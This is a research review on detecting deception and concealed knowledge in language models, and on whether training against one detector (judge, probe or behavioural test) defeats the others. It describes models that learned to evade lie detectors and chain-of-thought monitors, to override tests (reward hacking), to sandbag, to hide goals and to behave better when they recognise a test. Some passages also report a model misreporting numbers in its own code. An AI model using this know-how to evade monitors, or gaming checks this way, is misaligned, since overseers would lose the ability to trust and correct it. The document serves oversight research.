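In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied an indirect form of pressure on one detector. In preference learning, a labeller compares two replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind the labeller prefers. A labeller who can't spot a lie may prefer it to the truth, so the model learns to lie. Cundy and Gleave asked whether giving the labeller a lie detector would fix this or teach the model to evade the detector.

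They built a dataset called DolusChat, with about 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt that lists some facts, followed by a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the system prompt includes the fact that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful reply reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

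The detector entered the process in three steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the true labels. It read activations from the middle layer of the original model, usually Llama 3.1 8B.
2. They ran the probe on the remaining examples. If it flagged a reply, an expensive labeller who recognises lies reviewed that reply. If not, a cheap labeller decided.
3. They trained the model on the resulting preferences. The probe played no part in this step.

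The labellers were simulated. An undetected lie had a value of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1, and the chance of choosing the truthful reply was

exp(*R*truth) / (exp(*R*truth) + exp(*R*lie))

With these values, the labeller chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the second figure, but their formula gives 12%.) Telling lies that the probe missed therefore earned the most reward, and the experiment tested whether the model would learn to do this.

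They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is off-policy, which means that the model learns from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a second model, trained to predict the labellers' preferences, rewards the better ones. Afterwards, GPT-4o judged how many of the trained model's replies were deceptive. Three of the runs show the range of outcomes:

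| Training method | Lies that the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly. Once the probe caught fewer than about 75% of lies during labelling, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several replies to each question and gives feedback on all of them, so the model can learn which lies are rewarded. DPO uses one fixed pair of replies per question, so the model has little chance to separate what fools the probe from everything else in the reply.

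The third condition was how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO includes a KL divergence penalty for answering differently from a reference model. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, models trained with weak penalties told undetected lies in around 90% of replies, while strong penalties brought deception close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 91%, probably because the preference data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward to favour them.

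The probe's signal remained even in the evasive models. In the run with 93% deception, nearly all the replies scored below the threshold used during labelling, but many deceptive ones scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught some of the lies but also raised more false alarms.

#### The effect of scale

Larger models might be better at finding a detector's weaknesses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* by repeating the GRPO experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during each run so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

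With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline was robust for Llama when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, although the team ran few experiments on the largest model. Undetected lies can become rarer because a model lies less or because its lies are easier to detect, and this measure doesn't separate the two. At lower detection rates, the larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the larger models lied less to begin with, which offset this preference.

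A cheaper version, which rejects every flagged reply instead of sending it to an expensive labeller, did about as well. It left 10–20% undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90% of lies.

High detection rates are hard to achieve on unfamiliar data, however. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest replies from the Llama models. A probe trained on the honesty test MASK flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For the Qwen models, the DolusChat probe flagged 1.9% of honest replies and the MASK probe flagged between 43% and 67%. The best probes for hidden goals described at the start typically missed more than half of the lies at a 2% false positive rate. If the DolusChat results apply to these probes, reinforcement learning with one of them at that threshold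 would be well inside the range of detection rates that produced evasive models.

Neither study shows what would have happened to a different kind of detector. The judge, GPT-4o, recognised lies that the probe missed, but its verdicts were also the study's labels, so any lie that fooled it would have counted as an honest reply. The test was also easy for a judge, because the truth was always in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that monitors reading the text can easily spot these lies and will outperform probes.

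### Penalising what a monitor flags

Most research on direct pressure concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might alter the tests that grade it. Reward hacking differs from hiding knowledge, but experimenters can easily check whether it happened.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model when a judge found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) recount in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that the penalty could make the model's reasoning obscure without stopping the cheating, leaving the judge with less to find.

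*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to pass the tests it could see while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. The team picked a version of the model that often concealed its cheating and found that it cheated on 86% of programming problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the attempts that cheated and 2.9% of those that didn't cheat, a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. An alarm was therefore weak evidence that the model was *not* cheating. Because the team deliberately chose a bad version, this is a severe case and shouldn't be taken as typical.

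Wong and colleagues tested judges and activation probes as monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems in which it could cheat by overriding the tests, and penalised it whenever the monitor flagged cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating. The team then replaced the monitor with the true labels, some flipped at random so that 90% or 70% were correct. These artificial monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

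This is because random errors have no pattern to learn. With the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues estimate that the expected reward would be 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and no way of cheating would reliably do better. A real monitor makes the same mistakes each time, so training can steer the model towards them. The two-score calculation leaves this out because it uses only the size of the errors and how strongly they are correlated.

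The experiments with probes also show how training can create new errors. At first, the model benefited from errors that the probe already made on the original model. Later in training, the probe began to make new errors as well.

A probe trained on examples of cheating from the same environment suppressed cheating much better. But in runs that its training examples didn't come from, its scores drifted about as far as the failed probe's. So a developer can't infer from a model's good behavior that a detector is still intact.

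#### Failure carries over within a kind

Wong and colleagues also scored some of the trained models with judges that had played no part in training. This allows a simple measure of transfer:

carry-over = accuracy lost by a detector outside training / accuracy lost by the detector used in training

In the first three runs against a Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, fell by 34%, 33% and 30%, or 0.7 to 0.8 times as much. The equivalent ratio of errors in the two-score calculation is *r*, so these judges resemble the case in which the second detector nearly hides the gap. The comparison is loose because a loss of accuracy is not the same as an error in a score.

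The estimates are also uncertain. For each of the three judges, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from less than 20% to about 50%, and Wong and colleagues say the result may reflect weak judges or poor prompts. When they used different judges in training, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy, although all had been about equally accurate beforehand. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will remain when used in training.

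Similarly, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues found in *Neural Chameleons* (2025) that when a model learns to evade some activation probes, it can also evade probes it has never encountered.

Both results fit the earlier evidence that detectors with similar training or inputs share errors. They give an auditor little reason to expect a second judge to expose a model trained against the first. They don't show what would happen if the second detector were a probe. The experiments with judges also didn't train a model against a combined score from a judge and a probe, so only the calculation supports the prediction for that case.

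### Training that includes no detector

Detectors can fail without anyone training against them. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to replies that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two equally good responses, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

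By the end of training, the models were following the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average. A judge that saw the instructions and the reasoning, but not the final reply, flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. No monitor had penalised the reasoning, and the reward depended only on the reply, so training did not favour reasoning that matched the reply.

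A behavioural test would have caught every breach of the word limit by counting words, so in this experiment one kind of detector failed while another was unaffected. But that test works because the experimenters knew what to count, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't know. Yan and Hewitt had some success with a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. They asked a language model to infer from examples what the reward favoured, then added its description to the prompts during training. The judge's performance rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

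Training for efficiency has a smaller effect. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a large open-weight model from OpenAI for shorter reasoning, then had a judge rate from 0 to 4 how complete and understandable the reasoning was. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

Some developers are experimenting with a more drastic saving, in which the model reasons in internal states instead of words. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared such models with ones that reason in text. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be, and tried to detect whether it had changed the model's answer. When the model reasoned internally, there was no written reasoning for a judge to read, but a probe on the activations at the answer still worked. The probe was also the most consistent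 detector across both kinds of model. On maths problems, monitors that could read written reasoning did about as well as the probe.

An auditor would hope for this pattern, because the evidence disappeared from the text but remained in the activations. However, the models had only 1 billion parameters, they weren't concealing anything, and their training didn't reward them for fooling a probe. The result shows that a probe can still work after a model changes how it reasons, but not that it would still work after training against a judge.

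### The missing experiment

To test whether training against a judge, a probe or a behavioural test also disables the other two, researchers could train a model against one and then measure how well the others detect the same concealed knowledge. No published experiment appears to have done this across all three kinds of detector. This is the central gap in the evidence on combining detectors, and the few experiments that come close have had mixed results.

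The clearest sign that training against one detector can weaken others involves judges that see only a model's final output. According to research by Drori and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues, training against such a judge may also make the chain of thought less revealing. But the output and the chain of thought are both text from the same model, so they may be more closely connected to each other than either is to the activations a probe reads.

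*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), from which Cooney and colleagues took four of their hidden behaviours, comes closer to comparing different kinds of detector. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either demonstrations of the behaviour or documents describing it. They then trained it not to confess when questioned, using a milder or a stronger method. Using every combination, they made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

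The models were trained against self-report, a behavioural detector, while some of the agent's tools read activations. For models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded 40% of the time by ordinary questioning and 47% with an internal tool. For those trained on demonstrations, internal tools made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse.

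This could mean that training a model not to confess also removes evidence from its activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues measured the agent's success, not the tools' accuracy, and they found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. Some behavioural methods also remained effective. One tool had an auxiliary model write many pieces of text for the subject model to continue outside the chat format. With this tool, the agent reached the right answer on models trained on documents 87% of the time after the milder training and 83% after the stronger. On models trained on demonstrations, most of the benefit from tools of this type disappeared after the stronger training. The way the behaviour was trained into the model seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a tool used text or activations.

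The sandbagging game provides slight evidence that training against one type of detector can leave another effective. The red team could train its models only against text-based methods, and the probes still gave Cedar high deception scores. But the probes gave no usable evidence on Oak, and one success on two models is too little to estimate how often training against one detector defeats another.

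Training can also improve different kinds of detector together. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that helps to predict the answer that follows it. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought with their answers, and computed

reward = [log *P*(answer given its own reasoning) − log (average *P*(answer given each sampled reasoning))] / length of answer

The reward was high when an answer was much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in the other samples. A second term discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from given reasoning, so that it could not easily turn its reasoning into a private code. The training did not use a monitor.

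On the model that had learned to evade its monitor, this method raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm went from about 0.5 to almost 10, and the model also cheated less. On other models that had not been trained to evade detection, the method helped both chain-of-thought judges and activation probes predict unsafe behaviour better. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that a similar reward can keep reasoning from becoming obscure even when training includes a monitor.

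The damage from optimisation pressure is therefore partly reversible, and a judge and a probe can respond to the same change in a model. If one kind of training can help both, another might harm both, but nobody has shown that training against only one of them also harms the other.

A direct experiment would start with several models whose secrets the experimenters have confirmed. They would train three copies of each model, one against a judge, one against a probe and one against a behavioural test. A fourth copy would get the same training without any detector, because ordinary training can also degrade a detector. Afterwards, they would have to check that each copy still held its secret and still denied it. Otherwise, they might mistake a model that had become honest, or had forgotten the secret, for one that had learned to evade detection.

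They could then calculate the carry-over from each kind of detector to the others. If it were near zero, a detector of another kind could expose a model trained to pass the first. If it were 0.7 or 0.8, like the figure between judges, a model trained to defeat one detector would usually look honest to the rest. Wong and colleagues have released environments in which they trained the same model against judges and probes, so other researchers could run part of this experiment on reward hacking now. The experiment would be harder to run on hidden knowledge, because the experimenters would have to establish what each model believed before and after the training.

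## Can one detector be kept back as an independent check?

People who train machine learning systems usually set aside part of their data as a test set. They train the system on the rest, then measure it on the test set, where a system that has only memorised its training examples will do badly. A developer can treat detectors the same way, using some in training and holding out at least one to measure the result. A held-out detector plays no part in training or in choosing between models.

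Suppose a judge and a probe each flag about 40% of a model's answers on a sensitive subject. The model is then trained against the judge, while the probe is held out. If the judge now flags 3% and the probe still flags 35%, the model has probably learned to avoid the judge's flags without becoming much more honest. If both flag 3%, the model might be honest, or it might have shifted towards dishonest answers that both detectors miss. The probe can't distinguish these cases because its scores can be wrong, unlike the correct answers in a test set.

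A similar gap can appear between whole benchmarks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of tentative tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also misreported numbers in its own code and cheated on a programming task outside the benchmark. Overall, it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5, which the benchmark alone would not have shown.

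### How repeated testing wears out the check

A developer who acts on a held-out detector's results is selecting for models that pass it, even if its scores never enter the training reward. Suppose the detector misses 30% of concealing models, and the developer retrains and retests until a candidate passes. If every candidate still conceals something and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates passes is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

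| Concealing candidates tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

Suppose also that honest models pass 90% of the time. A pass at the first attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, which lowers the probability of concealment from 50% to 25%. If the developer reports only that one of up to five candidates passed, the ratio is about 0.83 and the probability falls only to 45%. The full record could reverse the conclusion, because four failures followed by a pass would be 800 times as likely if all five candidates conceal something as if all five are honest.

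That last figure assumes that retraining never changes whether the model conceals. If each new candidate had an independent 50% chance of concealing something, one that passed would still have a 25% chance of doing so, no matter how many earlier candidates had failed. The probability therefore depends on what the developer changed between tests. Removing training data that rewarded concealment might fix the problem, but repeating the same training with a different random starting point probably would not.

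Real candidates are not independent either, because they usually descend from the same model and tend to pass or fail together. This makes the true chance lower than 83%. On the other hand, a developer who sees which answers the detector flagged can retrain the model on those answers, which could raise the pass rate well above 30% per attempt. Reporting only a pass or a fail would give the developer less information.

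The developer can also limit the number of looks in advance. For the overall chance of passing a concealing model to stay at 30% over five looks, the detector could pass only about 7% of such models each time. That would require a stricter threshold, which would cause more false alarms. Whatever the limit, the developer should record every test, including those of abandoned models.

Eventually the developer has to replace the detector. The developer can then use the old one in training, but the new one needs to rely on different assumptions or data. A second judge may be a poor replacement for the first, since the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments tended to fail together.

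### Training on every detector or reserving some

A detector kept in reserve can't help train a model to be honest, which is a drawback if it is the best one available. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the DolusChat experiments, Cundy (2025) calls training with lie detectors potentially very powerful. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI added a chain-of-thought judge to the training reward and got more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimisation was light. Training with several detectors at once might also leave a model few ways to evade them all, making honesty the easiest way to score well.

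The argument for keeping a detector back is that its signal becomes weaker evidence once a model has trained on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning, like its activations, may contain information that training rewards it for leaving out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If training also rewards innocent-looking reasoning, we have less reason to expect the reasoning to contain that information.

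A signal left out of training also helps to show whether the training worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in one and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI warns that part of the drop may come from the models getting better at recognising tests, and that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. That reasoning was not entirely left out of training, since the models had been taught to reason about scheming.

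The two sides are closer than they first appear. Cundy also stresses that developers need good validation to know whether training with a lie detector is working, and a detector that took part in the training can't provide it alone. The disagreement is mostly about how many detectors to reserve, and it depends on facts that nobody has measured for hidden knowledge:

- How many lies does the detector catch as training proceeds? A rate measured on the original model is not enough, because training can produce new kinds of lie.
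- How much does training against one kind of detector damage the others? If the damage is small, a developer can train on a judge and keep a probe as a check. If it is large, training on any detector uses up some of the value of all of them.
- How much honesty does each additional detector produce? If the third adds little to training, it is worth more as a check.

For now, holding a detector back from training looks safer, because even the best probes for hidden goals miss enough lies that training against them risks teaching a model to evade them.

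A developer can also avoid part of this choice by training with a reward that doesn't rely on a detector. Anwar and colleagues improve a model's reasoning with a reward that uses no monitor and no labels. But a developer who tries several versions of the method and keeps the one a judge rates best is still selecting on that judge.

### What developers do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, its guidelines say that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. In effect,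 graders score the model's actions, while its reasoning is held back for monitoring. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof transcripts and for limits that block a run if the model recognises tests too often. They are recommendations, and they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

Keeping the reasoning separate is difficult because graders can be shown it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed. That is reassuring, but the available tests could have missed subtle damage.

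A held-out detector can also weaken without anyone training on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that some changes let models do more without written reasoning. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes from pre-release tests that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Developers therefore need to remeasure a held-out detector's error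 rates for each new model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates how well it can monitor a model during training and again before deployment, and requires a safety review between stages. This catches problems earlier than a single final test, but each review that can send a model back for more training is another chance for the detectors' results to influence the model.

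OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring models in use with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews transcripts, an investigative agent and a human response. Where the probes come first, later layers would normally never see what they miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* reports that OpenAI therefore also reviews a random sample of the activity the probes don't flag. The sample can show how often the reviewer catches something the probes missed, but it can't reveal cases that both miss.

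All these checks depend on the developer's own records. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company test its stated safety claims and publish what they find. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims to test, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. To check the claim about training rewards, evaluators need training records, which could also show whether a held-out detector had stayed out of training.

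Outside evaluators could hold a reserved detector and its log, which would stop a developer from testing privately and reporting only the passes. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

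### How to specify a combined test

Before looking at any results, the auditor should write down which detectors the test will use, their thresholds and how it will combine their scores. Otherwise, it is too easy to find a rule that gives the expected answer. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 examples whose prompts and trivia questions did not appear in the main test of prompted lies. Even with that separation, the results did not predict how the detectors would do on trained secrets, where most of them did much worse. A combined test should therefore hold back whole models and whole types of secret as well as individual questions.

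The test also needs honest models with odd habits, like the double negatives and language switching in the sandbagging game. Ordinary honest models may never set off two detectors at once, so testing only those would underestimate how often both detectors give a false alarm on the same model.

Results should include joint errors as well as individual ones, because individual miss rates don't show whether a second detector catches anything the first missed. With three or more detectors, the results should include a count of each combination of alarms and non-alarms, with separate counts for concealing and honest models.

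Each detector should also produce its score before anyone combines the evidence. A test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that more evidence can make a single judge worse. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), one OpenAI model read records of violations that another OpenAI model had committed in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or a reason for the decline. The institute said that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to read the full reasoning. A safer design would have the judge rate the actions first, then the reasoning, and keep both ratings.

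### When only the probe raises an alarm

Suppose a model denies knowing who employs the user. It gives much the same answer to every paraphrase of the question, and a judge finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning, but a deception probe flags most of the denials. The evidence on Cedar conflicted in a similar way in the sandbagging game, and the blue team trusted the text, which looked clean.

If each detector flags 70% of concealing models and 10% of honest ones, and all three are independent, a flag from only one of them multiplies the odds of concealment by 7 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.8. This lowers a starting probability of 50% to 44%. But the behavioural test and the judge both rely on what the model writes. If these two always miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms, their failure to flag a model counts as only one piece of evidence. A flag from the third detector alone then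 raises the probability from 50% to 70%. The same results can therefore make concealment look less or more likely, depending on whether the detectors make the same errors, and averaging the three scores would hide this.

Clean reasoning may also deserve less weight than it gets in this calculation. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, similarly reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The auditor needs new evidence that distinguishes between the possible explanations:

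| Explanation | Next test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too low for this model | Score a large, varied set of its ordinary replies | Many ordinary replies also exceed the threshold |
| The probe responds to denials in general | Ask about things the model can't know, such as the user's age | Truthful denials score just as high |
| A harmless habit of style sets off the probe | Remove the habit from the denials, and add it to honest replies | The high scores follow the habit |
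| The model knows and does not write it down | Set tasks where the employer matters but the question doesn't mention it | The model uses the fact it denies knowing |
| The judge overlooked a sign | Use a judge from another developer, with and without the reasoning | The new judge finds a sign, or the reasoning changes its verdict |
| The model behaves well because it recognises a test | Repeat the questions in settings that look like ordinary use | The model's behaviour changes |
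| Training taught the model to keep its reasoning clean | Check whether graders saw the reasoning, and test an earlier version | The earlier version writes down the fact |

The first three tests take few resources, so they should usually come first. Follow-up questions can help with several of the others. OpenAI found that reading the reasoning these questions prompt makes models easier to monitor. The auditor can also test for recognition by telling the model that it is in a test. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on it fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed.

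More than one explanation may be true. For example, a habit of style may raise the probe's scores on a model that also conceals something, so finding the habit doesn't rule out concealment. The auditor should check whether the denials still score higher than truthful denials written in the same style. The follow-up tests are also further looks at the model, so the auditor should record them all and decide beforehand which results would count as an explanation. If none of them explains the alarm, the case stays open, and the auditor can't confidently claim that the model isn't hiding anything.
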